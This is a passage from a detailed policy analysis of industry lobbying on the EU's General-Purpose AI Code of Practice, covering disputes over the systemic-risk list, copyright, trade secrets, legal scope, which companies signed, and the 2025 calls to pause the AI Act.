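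The final Code was a compromise. Discrimination stayed off the list, but providers must draw on it as an example when they compile their candidate risks. The chairs also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk, and put democratic processes back into the description of manipulation.

### Manipulation

In April 2025, after discrimination had been removed from the list of systemic risks, Microsoft asked for harmful manipulation to be removed too. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that manipulation was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. It also said manipulation was "especially difficult to measure at the model level", because manipulative behaviour usually comes from features added when a company turns a model into a product. Finally,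 it noted that the Act already prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques.

The point about measurement has some merit. A tester can have volunteers talk to a model and compare how far their opinions shift with those of a control group. The result is some evidence of how persuasive the model is in that setting, but much weaker evidence of what would happen in an election, where the effect would depend on how many people used the product, what data it had about them and what else they were reading.

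Other listed risks depend on the product too, since a model is more useful to a hacker when it can run software. The third draft addressed this by requiring evaluations to take account of the systems others could foreseeably build the model into. Microsoft also wanted to remove that requirement and make the context of a product "an optional risk management indicator". But a risk that appears mainly in products is hard to measure if providers don't have to test models as parts of products. Microsoft's worry that a model provider can't foresee every product was reasonable, but the requirement covered only reasonably foreseeable ones.

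Microsoft's standard, that listed risks must be "assessable at model level", resembled one the chairs had used. In the second draft, the chairs explained that they had chosen risks that model providers could meaningfully assess with methods that existed "or can reasonably be developed", and they included manipulation on that basis. They deleted this and other practical criteria from the third draft because such considerations might change. Microsoft's version left out the allowance for methods not yet developed, which is the part of the criterion that matters most in a young field.

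Microsoft may have cared more about keeping the list short than about manipulation in particular, since it reused a sentence about measurement that the joint industry paper had applied to a different risk.

The existing prohibition doesn't replace an assessment, because it forbids certain uses of AI systems but doesn't require a model's developer to find out before release how well the model manipulates people.

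The chairs kept manipulation on the list but rewrote its description. The third draft had said, as a guide, that the risk exists if it "cannot, without reasonable doubt, be ruled out" that a model would enable a system to use the prohibited techniques. Hardly any provider could have met that standard, because tests are poor at proving that a danger is absent. The final version refers instead to strategic attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and to whether the model significantly enhances capabilities for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. Microsoft didn't get manipulation removed, as it had wanted, but the new description is easier to test a model against.

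### Weapons, loss of control and automated research

Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, made the broadest case that the list was speculative. In Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, it regretted the choice to "enshrine two of the most problematic categories". It didn't name the two, and went on to argue against three of the four listed risks:

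- On biological weapons, it quoted a study which concluded that current language models and biological design tools "do not pose an immediate risk".
- On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that the most advanced models played a major role in problems such as misinformation on platforms. It also objected that developers could decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" or as "manipulation".
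- It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

Hugging Face considered only cyber offence concrete enough to measure and mitigate. It was mainly concerned about small and open developers. It argued that without a scientific consensus on a risk, nobody can prove that they have assessed it properly. Large companies could still produce loosely related studies, but small ones that relied on shared, published methods could not. Hugging Face therefore wanted the other three risks to become optional at least until the Code's next review, which it expected in two years.

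The claim about weapons was soon out of date. Two months later Anthropic could not rule out this danger in Claude Opus 4, and by the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's uplift study had found that a model helped non-experts write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. There is now evidence of the risk, although a protocol is still a long way from an attack. Even the study that Hugging Face quoted had called for better ways of understanding how future models could increase biological risks.

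Loss of control is harder to judge, because a test can show that a model has the abilities it would need without showing whether it would use them. Those abilities improved fast, and by May 2026 the best models had reached the limits of METR's tests of autonomous software work. That does not show that people will lose control of a model, but it makes the comparison with science fiction much less convincing.

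Hugging Face had a better point about definitions. It objected in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft, that loss of control had no clear definition or threat model, and the draft did give the risk only a single vague sentence. The final Code is more precise, referring to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

#### Automated AI research

The first draft listed the use of models for AI research and development as a separate risk. The Europe Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, asked for this entry to be removed. The committee wrote in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) that faster AI development "should not be seen as detrimental" to European science.

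This fits none of the three kinds of objection. The committee thought the effect was good, which is closer to the argument from competitiveness. It didn't claim that the effect was speculative or unmeasurable, and it answered only half of the chairs' concern that faster research could lead to unpredictable developments in the most powerful models. Nothing suggests that the committee was acting for AI companies, and the ACM describes itself as a non-lobbying organisation.

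Hugging Face objected on different grounds, saying that automated research was not itself a hazard and at most contributed to other risks. The chairs came close to accepting this in the second draft, where they wrote that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" and moved automated research into the entry on human oversight. Providers still have to consider the danger, because loss of control in the final Code includes risks from models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems.

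### Critics on both sides called the list unscientific

Hugging Face had open-source developers to defend, but campaigners for fundamental rights made a similar criticism of the first draft. CDT (2024) complained that the list neglected "evidenced current risks" in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". Hugging Face thought the list favoured these risks because several large developers had already published safety frameworks covering them and would find them easiest to accept. It suggested starting instead from failures with known precedents, such as faulty AI-written code causing an outage like the one at the security company CrowdStrike.

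The critics agreed on the problem but wanted different changes to the list. In response to the third draft, CDT asked for more risks to be added. Hugging Face wanted weapons, manipulation and loss of control taken off. Google and Microsoft had asked for discrimination to be removed, and Microsoft then asked for manipulation to be removed too. If the chairs had granted every request for removal, including the one about automated research, only cyber offence would have been left.

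Calling a risk speculative doesn't settle how much priority it deserves, because the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. In its simplest form:

expected harm = probability × number of people harmed

Suppose discrimination by a widely used model is certain to harm 100,000 people, and an attack that a model makes possible has a 1% chance of harming 10 million. The expected harm is 100,000 people in both cases. If the chance of the attack is instead 1 in 10,000, its expected harm falls to 1,000 people. The ranking depends on a probability nobody can estimate well, and the two harms also differ in kind.

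CDT and Hugging Face were therefore right that the evidence didn't establish the chairs' order of priorities, but it didn't establish the reverse order either. The chairs relied on the precautionary principle, and wrote in the third draft that leaving room for further risks would avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set" at a time of high uncertainty.

The precautionary principle supports keeping uncertain dangers on the list, but it does not justify leaving documented ones off. To justify that, the chairs had to rely on their reading of the Act and their view that other laws were a better fit. Another drawback of Hugging Face's proposal to wait for the next review was that the Code would no longer have required every provider to gather the evidence the review would need. Large developers could still have chosen to study weapons and loss of control.

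## Objections on copyright, trade secrets and legal scope

Companies resisted outside testing and parts of the risk list, but they may have fought harder over copyright. Someone from a non-profit working on AI governance, speaking anonymously, told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry pushback on external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In its paper to a Swedish ministry, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the Code because it concerned the data collection that AI models depend on.

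Neither statement is strong evidence alone. The first is one person's impression, though people in AI governance presumably follow the safety rules closely and have little reason to understate the dispute over them. The second comes from a lobby group, and lobbyists tend to describe any provision they want changed as decisive. The companies' own papers are better evidence of what they objected to and why.

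### What the copyright measures required

Training a model involves copying huge amounts of text, images and other works. EU law requires the rightsholder's permission for this copying unless an exception applies. The 2019 Copyright Directive has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. A company can rely on it if it has lawful access to the works and the rightsholders have not opted out.

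The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* turned the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy into eleven measures. The joint industry paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, objected to six of them by number. The two most notable disputes were over third-party datasets and opt-outs.

Providers get much of their data from others, by buying it or downloading public collections. For private datasets, the draft asked them to seek assurances from the supplier about copyright and lawful access, and to check that these were plausible. Without sufficient assurances, as with many public datasets, the provider would examine the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents, but would not have to check every work.

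The joint paper objected that for public datasets there may be nobody to ask, and that the standard of review was unclear. The first point is true, but it was the reason for the sampling. The second objection is stronger. If a random sample of 300 items contains no infringing works, about 1% of the dataset could still be infringing. In a dataset of a billion items, that could be nearly 10 million works, and the draft did not specify whether such a result was good enough.

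The dispute over opt-outs concerned robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid. The file covers a website rather than individual works, and only the site's owner controls it, so a photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site can't use it to opt out. The draft therefore also called for best efforts to respect other machine-readable opt-outs, including ones attached to individual works.

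The joint paper called this "extremely problematic". It said that no authoritative source exists on who owns the rights to a work, so a provider can't tell whether an opt-out attached to a work is genuine. In the one-page *AI Act Code of Practice*, Google told members of the Bundestag that the opt-out mechanisms were impossible to implement. Of the copyright objections, these came closest to the argument that the science was immature, but the problem was the lack of a registry and common standards, which companies and rightsholders could build.

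### Did the draft reverse the burden of proof?

Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* asked the chairs to delete the measures on datasets and lawful access, arguing that the measures reversed the burden of proof. The joint paper made the same argument and warned that developers might have to prove that their systems did not infringe copyright.

In a copyright lawsuit, the person who alleges infringement normally has to prove it. The draft would not have changed this, since a voluntary code can't alter national court procedure, and the draft stated that it left copyright law untouched. It would have required providers to document for the AI Office how they had checked their data. Regulators often ask for such records from companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

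The companies' worry was still reasonable in practical terms. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books has to prove it, usually without seeing the training data. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council complained to Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had used authors' works without asking and "now we have to prove they used it". If a company had to keep records of where its datasets came from, a court might order it to hand over those records. The novelist would still have the burden of proof, but it would be easier to meet, which gave companies a financial reason to oppose the measure.

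### From the second draft to the final text

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party datasets | Seek assurances on copyright, check them, sample if necessary | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts, following widely used standards | Best efforts, for standardised or widely adopted protocols | Provider must comply with such protocols |
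| Piracy websites | Reasonable measures to exclude widely known ones | Reasonable efforts to exclude those that European courts or authorities have recognised | Provider must exclude those that European courts or authorities have recognised |
| Infringing output | Best efforts to prevent "overfitting" | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards |
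| Complaints | About unauthorised use of works | About breaches of the Code | About breaches of the Code, with a duty to act on them in reasonable time |

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained many of the copyright concessions that companies had demanded. That is broadly right, but both of the group's main examples are inaccurate. It said that due diligence on datasets had become "reasonable efforts", but the second draft had also required only reasonable and proportionate efforts. The third draft instead narrowed what providers had to check, from the copyright status of the data to whether the crawler that collected it had obeyed robots.txt. The group also said that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model had become a duty to make reasonable efforts. The third draft kept that ban and exempted only open-source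 models. The wording that became softer was in a separate measure, on models that memorise their training data.

The chairs dropped the measure on third-party datasets from the final Code, which gave Microsoft and the providers behind the joint paper one of their main copyright requests in full. Elsewhere the chairs made the duties narrower but firmer. A provider has to keep its crawlers away from fewer piracy sites than under the second draft, but *EU Publishes Final Draft of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm William Fry, notes that reasonable efforts are no longer enough for those sites.

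CCIA Europe, the trade association that had accused the chairs of a rushed process, said in its statement on the final Code that the copyright section "has worsened", with "new disproportionate measures" on complaints, search engines and the development of opt-out mechanisms. All three measures were already in the third draft, and CCIA's blog Project DISCO had criticised the process for opt-out standards while the Code was still a draft. The clause on search engines only encourages their owners not to let a website's opt-out from AI training harm its place in search results. CCIA Europe had a better case on complaints, because signatories now have to act on them diligently. It did not mention that the dataset measure had been removed.

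Rightsholders, by contrast, thought the Code protected them too little. After the third draft, Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents news publishers, told Euronews that no code might be better than this one. He objected that copyright law requires companies to have lawful access to a work, not just to make an effort, Kroet reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. The German publishers' association Börsenverein (2025) complained that the draft settled open legal questions at authors' expense. It also warned AI companies that they could follow the Code and still lose a copyright lawsuit.

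The companies said the Code required more than the AI Act did, and the publishers said it required less than copyright law did. Both could be right, because Article 53 of the Act requires only a policy for complying with copyright law, while copyright law prohibits infringement itself.

### Trade secrets

The second draft also listed the documentation that providers would keep about each model, including the number of parameters, any departures from standard architecture, the amount of training data from each source, the number and type of chips used and the energy used in training. Providers would also have recorded which firms managed the people who labelled training data, where those people worked and how many there were.

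The joint paper said that much of this would reveal trade secrets. It proposed replacing exact parameter counts with broad bands, and the description of all tests and their results with a "general statement". It also objected to disclosing data centre locations because of the risk of physical attacks. It argued that no standard methods existed for measuring energy use or the computing power needed to run a model. This is similar to its argument about evaluations, but weaker, because the draft accepted estimates of energy use. An imprecise electricity figure is also less likely than an imprecise evaluation to mislead anyone about whether a model is safe.

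By April 2025 Microsoft's list was shorter. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it welcomed that the transparency section was now closer to the Act. It still wanted to describe the effects of its architectural choices instead of the choices themselves. It also wanted to leave out its methods for generating synthetic training data and the computing power a model uses when it runs. The draft required the quantity of training data to two significant figures, and Microsoft asked to report a range instead.

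The last request sounds minor, but the quantity of data is one of the two numbers needed to estimate training compute. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, and suppose the provider may report its training data as "10 to 100 trillion tokens". The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token then gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 4.2 × 10^24

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^12) ≈ 4.2 × 10^25

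If a provider reported its training compute as a range that included the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the AI Office could not use it to check whether the provider had put its model in the right tier. Rounding to two significant figures would distort the estimate by at most 5%. Microsoft didn't say how wide its ranges should be, and narrow ones would do less harm.

The risk to trade secrets depends on who sees the information. Most of the information listed in the draft was for the AI Office, on request, or for companies building on the model, and the draft only encouraged providers to consider making it public. Google, however, told members of the Bundestag that the draft contained a sprawling list of information that providers would have to publish. Officials who receive such information must keep it confidential. The final *Model Documentation Form* adds that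 a request from the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose.

Information given to companies that build on a model is harder to keep secret, because there may be thousands of them and some may be competitors. The trade-secret objection is therefore stronger for that information than for items that only the AI Office can request. Under the second draft, four of the details Microsoft still opposed in April were already reserved for the AI Office and national authorities: architectural departures, data quantities, synthetic data methods and computing power.

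### Did the Code go beyond the Act?

Almost every industry paper argued legal overreach, whatever measure it was discussing. The Code's official role, as quoted in the law firm Paul Weiss's *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, is to help providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". That is a strict standard, but a code that makes a general duty concrete always adds some detail, so the dispute is about when a detail becomes a new duty.

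#### Documentation

Two annexes set out what the documentation required by Article 53 must contain. According to the joint paper, the draft Code's requirements on model parameters, among other things, went "far beyond the legal text". But *Annex XI* (2024), which lists what providers must give the AI Office, includes "the architecture and number of parameters". The same words appear in *Annex XII*, which lists what providers must give companies that build on the model. The claim of overreach is therefore wrong about the parameter count. The providers were trying to use the Code to replace the number the legislators had required with a vaguer figure.

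One legal argument remained. Article 53 protects trade secrets in the information providers share with other companies, and a provider could argue that this protection covers its parameter count. But that would be a dispute about how to read the Act, and it would arise even if there were no Code.

Microsoft had a stronger case when it objected to reporting the computing power used to run a model. It pointed out that the Act covers only the computing power used to develop one. The chairs could reply that Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain "at least", so the list is not complete. But a company can hardly treat an item as an existing obligation when it is not in the law.

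#### Copyright policy

Article 53 requires providers to have "a policy to comply with Union law" on copyright and, in particular, to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The joint paper proposed removing the measure on opt-outs made by means other than robots.txt. This is hard to reconcile with the Article, because the reference to state-of-the-art technologies would mean very little if providers only had to read robots.txt files.

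The joint paper correctly said that the Article does not mention complaints from rightsholders. A complaints procedure may be a sensible part of a compliance policy, but the Act doesn't require one. The final Code still includes one. It is less clear whether the Act requires checks on third-party datasets. The Article doesn't mention suppliers, but a company that copies a dataset for training is itself copying the works in it, and a policy that ignored this would leave out a large part of what copyright law covers. The final Code states that copyright law still applies to content that others have scraped, but it doesn't include the checks.

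The claim of overreach holds for some details but fails for others, including the parameter count and opt-outs. Companies also applied it selectively. In February 2025 Microsoft told the chairs not to treat recitals in the Act's preamble as enforceable obligations, but in April it relied on a recital to argue that outside testing was optional. Both positions are defensible, because lawyers use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but Microsoft gave recitals more weight when they helped its case.

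Other trade associations were less worried about legal scope by July. BSA, a software association whose members include Microsoft, found the final Code better aligned with the Act and welcomed its protection of trade secrets, but still asked the Commission to consider giving companies more time (BSA, 2025). The German digital association Bitkom said in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) that the Code had become simpler and closer to the legal text, but warned about difficult risk assessments and bureaucracy.

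### Who signed

Signing the Code, or refusing to, has consequences for a company, so it says somewhat more about priorities than a lobbying paper does.

On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

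Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the EU's code of practice for AI models. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets, according to Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Google still accepted every measure, as MLex reported in *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

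A day later Elon Musk's company xAI said that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, which covers systemic risks, model evaluations and outside testing. It rejected the other two chapters, which do not deal with evaluation, calling them "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

On 1 August Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The Commission does not explain the difference there. The full signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Mistral AI, whose chief executive had also signed a letter asking for a pause. Meta is still not on the list.

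A company that mainly doubted the science of evaluation could have done the opposite of xAI and signed only the chapters on transparency and copyright, but no company on the Commission's list did. This is some evidence that such doubts weren't decisive. However, publicly refusing only the safety chapter would have embarrassed a leading developer, and accepting it required nothing of the many small signatories with no model in the upper tier.

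### Stated reasons and real ones

Companies choose the reasons they give in public. Arguing that the Code exceeds the law's limits sounds better than saying they would rather not disclose what they trained on, and companies facing copyright lawsuits have to be careful about what they say on that subject.

This can be tested by comparing companies' public statements with papers they expected to stay confidential. In a confidential paper from early 2025, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Meta complained of "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation, as it did in public. The joint paper differs more from the public statements. It called access for outside evaluators a "red line", a term it didn't use for copyright, whereas Google's statement on signing mentioned copyright but not evaluators. The insider's ranking may therefore not hold for every company, although that red line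 concerned security and secrecy, not the state of the science.

Even confidential papers are written to persuade a ministry, so they don't show what executives said to each other. By the time of the public statements in July 2025, the chairs had added exceptions to the duty to use outside testers, so companies satisfied with these had less reason to raise the subject. But Google and xAI kept complaining about copyright even though the chairs had also dropped the dataset measure.

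Meta's motives are the least clear. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that Meta trained Llama 3 using LibGen, a collection of 7.5 million pirated books, which might explain a dislike of copyright rules. But the group also cites Open Future, which found that the third draft did not cover downloading pirated books. The final measures on piracy likewise apply to web crawling. Meta also did not oppose every EU code. In August, De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that the company had accepted a separate one on the transparency of AI-generated content.

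## The letters asking for a pause, and the Commission's refusal in July 2025

The AI Act itself set 2 August 2025 as the date the duties would begin, so changes to the Code could lighten them but not delay them. Between April and July 2025, governments, trade associations and chief executives asked the EU to move that date or pause the whole Act.

### The US government's letter

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission its objections to the third draft of the Code. The letter isn't public. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that it also went to several European governments and called the Code excessively burdensome. According to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the Americans wanted the EU to pause the entire Act unless it dealt with their concerns. MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* describes a request to pause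 the Act "or at least" fix the Code's flaws. A sufficiently rewritten Code would have met the request as MLex describes it, but not as Bloomberg does, because the letter also raised concerns about the Act itself.

Politico obtained the letter. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quoted the letter's claim that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" and its call for changes "to better enable AI innovation". The first is the argument from legal overreach, and the second is the argument from competitiveness. None of the published quotations is about the science of evaluating models, though other parts of the letter might be.

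Haeck noted that the letter echoed the complaints of US technology companies. Those companies kept negotiating. In May, an AI Office official said they were "very proactive" and that their attitude had not changed with the new US administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

### From "sufficient time" to "stop the clock"

EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*, the joint statement by ten industry associations in May, asked that companies have "sufficient time to comply" but did not ask for a postponement. Its main request was for a simpler Code. It objected to the mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments as burdensome and outside the Act's scope. It did not call the science immature, though it did say that standards in this area were "lacking or only beginning to emerge", which it gave as a reason why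 a code would be useful.

Poland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, brought the idea of a pause to EU ministers in *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a note for their meeting of 6 June. The EU had recently postponed some of its sustainability rules by a method known as "stop the clock". Poland suggested using it again "if compliance tools like standards are not available", and named the AI Act and a cybersecurity law as candidates.

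The suggestion is one row in a long table of ideas that the note attributes to stakeholders. In April the presidency had held a roundtable with the Commission and 13 industry bodies, two of which, DOT Europe and ITI, also signed the May statement. The proposal that became known as Poland's therefore came at least partly from industry.

Ministers disagreed about a pause. Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Czechia's deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, wanted to postpone everything not yet in force by two years. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said the task was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late. She also complained that talk of delay had made companies less willing to engage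 with the process.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, backed Poland the same day. Writing for the Chamber, Helzer and Torres (2025) noted that the Code was late but said the problem was "substance" as well as timing, so a finished Code would not have satisfied them. They also cited compliance costs of €300,000 to €400,000 for a small firm, but that figure applies to developers of high-risk systems and is irrelevant to the rules for models.

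Poland's own deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, took a more careful position, telling MLex that any delay should depend on whether the compliance tools were ready. For model providers, that meant the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, also reported the risk that a postponement would let industry slow its work on the standards. Standerski admitted that the timing was a problem, because the model duties would begin in August and the Commission did not plan to propose amendments until the last quarter of the year. He suggested that the Commission informally promise not to sue member states that failed to apply the law in the meantime. That would have helped model providers little, since the AI Office, not the member states, enforces their rules.

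Later in June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He told the Swedish parliament it was confusing that the Act should take effect "without there being common standards", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*. This was a fair complaint about high-risk systems, but for general-purpose models the legislators had anticipated the lack of standards and provided for the Code to take their place.

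Kristersson planned to raise the matter when EU leaders met on 26 June. That day CCIA Europe urged the leaders to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place", and said the rules for general-purpose models lacked guidance. It was right, since the Code, the Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider and the template for the public summary of training data were all still missing five weeks before the duties began. CCIA Europe also wanted the pause to last as long as "necessary standards remain unavailable". Standards for models were years away, so its request, read literally, went well beyond waiting for the Code.

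### The start-ups' letter

Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, began drafting a letter after hearing Kristersson's appeal. Within days, founders and investors including Anton Osika of the software company Lovable and the podcaster and investor Harry Stebbings had signed it. Sifted published the letter on 30 June in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). The signatories warned of a "rushed ticking time bomb" and, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), wanted a pause until there was legal clarity.

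The letters relied heavily on the argument that guidance was missing. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, counted 33 signatories and quoted their complaint that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". Caroli and Uuk replied that the rules did exist, in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and that companies had known the start date for a year. The duty to assess systemic risks was in force even without a code, but a company reading only Article 55 would not have known how much testing was enough.

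It is less clear that the model rules threatened many of these start-ups. Alexandru Voica of the video company Synthesia told Sifted that, without a common baseline, each member state would interpret and enforce the rules differently. That can happen with high-risk systems, which national authorities supervise, but the AI Office alone enforces the rules for models. Julia Elf, cofounder of Schildt's new company, feared that small firms couldn't afford to comply. Most small firms that fine-tune someone else's model don't become providers themselves. But the guidelines that settled this hadn't been published when she spoke, so start-ups had some reason to worry.

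### The EU AI Champions letter

Three days later, on 3 July, a group of European business leaders published the best-known appeal, an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three other commissioners, on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative. They asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, due to take effect in August 2026, and for general-purpose models, due to take effect in August 2025.

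The signatories said a pause would give companies time for "reasonable implementation", since guidelines and standards were still in development and the Code had "yet to be released". They also complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation, and wanted the EU to use the pause for "further simplification of the new rules", including those for models. They said they had detailed proposals ready.

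The two purposes are easy to confuse. A company waiting for guidance expects to comply with the law once the guidance arrives, while one waiting for simplification hopes the law will have changed by then. In Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025), Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said the signatories accepted the need for AI rules and that "their concern is legal certainty". They did accept that need, but a plan to rewrite a law during a pause doesn't make the law more certain.

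The letter argues for a delay on the grounds of missing guidance and competitiveness, with references to European "champions", sovereignty and the signal a delay would send to investors. It doesn't mention systemic risk or model evaluation, or claim that the dangers are speculative, that tests are unreliable or that outside assessors are scarce. CCIA Europe's June statement and the Chamber's article don't make scientific arguments either.

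#### Who signed it

Press reports put the number of signatories at 44 (Firstpost's *European firms in panic over EU's AI Act*), 46 (Caroli and Uuk) or 50 (Out-Law News). The initiative's published list has 58 names, probably because people kept signing after the first reports. Five of the 58 represent associations, such as the German Startup Association, and one represents the initiative. The other 52 represent companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Carrefour, BNP Paribas, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the board-game publisher Ravensburger.

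Neither Alphabet nor Meta is on the list of signatories, although TechDefused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* named both. The mistake is easy to make because Chee (2025) reported for Reuters, on the day the letter came out, that Google, Meta, Mistral and ASML had all called for a delay. Only Mistral and ASML had signed this letter. According to Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, Google had asked for something smaller, a grace period for complying with the Code.

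The initiative describes itself as "led by General Catalyst", an American venture capital firm, and Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) also reported that the firm had brought the coalition together. As an investor in technology companies, General Catalyst has an obvious interest in lighter rules for them, but that doesn't mean the chief executives of Airbus or TotalEnergies signed against their own judgement.

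Very few of the signatories build general-purpose models. Mistral clearly does. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices, and either could qualify, depending on how much computation it uses and the range of tasks its models can do. A few others may train models, but most of the 52 companies are customers and would have had no duties under the chapter they were asking to postpone.

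Some of the companies that asked for a pause might have lost by it. Article 53 requires model providers to give technical information to the companies that build on their models. If Mercedes-Benz puts a language model into a car, it benefits from knowing what the model can and can't do, and a two-year pause would have postponed its legal claim to that information.

Hugo Weber of the e-commerce software company Mirakl explained to Sifted why a customer might sign anyway. He feared that American developers would keep their newest models out of Europe if the EU over-regulated, putting European companies that depend on them at a disadvantage. This competitiveness argument is a sensible reason for a customer to care about other companies' duties. Weber's more specific complaints concerned AI systems. Nobody could tell him what counted as a "substantial modification" of a system, and he expected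 27 national regulators to read the Act differently. He said Mirakl was "comfortable with 90%" of the Act.

### What would have ended the pause

The appeals of spring and summer 2025 differed more in how a delay would end than in how it would begin.

| Who asked | Delay sought for the model rules | What would have ended it |
|---|---|---|
| US Mission, April | Whole Act on hold | EU deals with US objections |
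| Joint industry statement, May | No date; "sufficient time" | – |
| Standerski for Poland, June | Only if the Code was not ready | Code ready |
| Kavalírek for Czechia, June | Two years | Fixed date |
| CCIA Europe, 26 June | Until missing elements exist | Guidance and standards published |
| Start-ups, 30 June | Until there was legal clarity | Workable rules |
| EU AI Champions, 3 July | Two years | Fixed date, with rules simplified by then |

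In an undated joint letter, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a group of small businesses asked the Commission to delay only the high-risk rules, not the rules for general-purpose models. They wanted the delay to last until August 2027 or until six months after all the standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) were working, whichever was later. To support the request, they said that 15 of 45 standards had been published, one member state had a working sandbox, and eight of the 27 had named the authorities that would supervise the market.

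The small businesses made a better argument from missing guidance than the one in the Champions letter, because they said what was missing and tied the length of the delay to it. But their condition also has a weakness, which Standerski had heard from colleagues. If enforcement waits for the tools, it may never start. Companies help to write the standards, so an open-ended condition rewards them for being slow. A fixed date avoids this problem, but somebody has to justify the choice of date.

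### Was the missing Code a good reason for two years?

Under the Act's timetable, the Code was due on 2 May 2025 and the duties on 2 August, which gave providers 92 days to read one before the other began. The Code came out on 10 July, a week after the Champions letter, and left them 23 days. To give back the lost time, the EU would have had to postpone the duties by:

92 − 23 = 69 days

If the duties for general-purpose models had been delayed by as long as the Code was late, they would have begun about ten weeks later, on 10 October 2025. The signatories asked for about two years, more than ten times as long. The late Code therefore justified only that much of the delay, about ten weeks, and the letter offers simplification as the reason for the other 21 months or so.

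According to Sifted, EU officials presented the final draft of the Code to model providers on 2 July, the day before the letter came out. The signatories may not have known the Code was so close to release, although Mistral was in a better position to know. The letter's statement that the Code had "yet to be released" was still literally true.

The companies' strongest argument is that a model released in August 2025 was in training well before the Code existed. A provider has to document where its data came from and how it tested the model, and if the Code requires records that nobody kept, even 92 days to read it would not help much. But providers had a year's notice under the Act of what their documentation had to cover, and they could have kept extensive records from the start.

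#### Who made the Code late

Critics of the pause said that industry was asking for relief from a delay it had helped to cause. If they are right, missing guidance is a weaker argument for a pause, at least when it comes from the companies that contributed to the delay.

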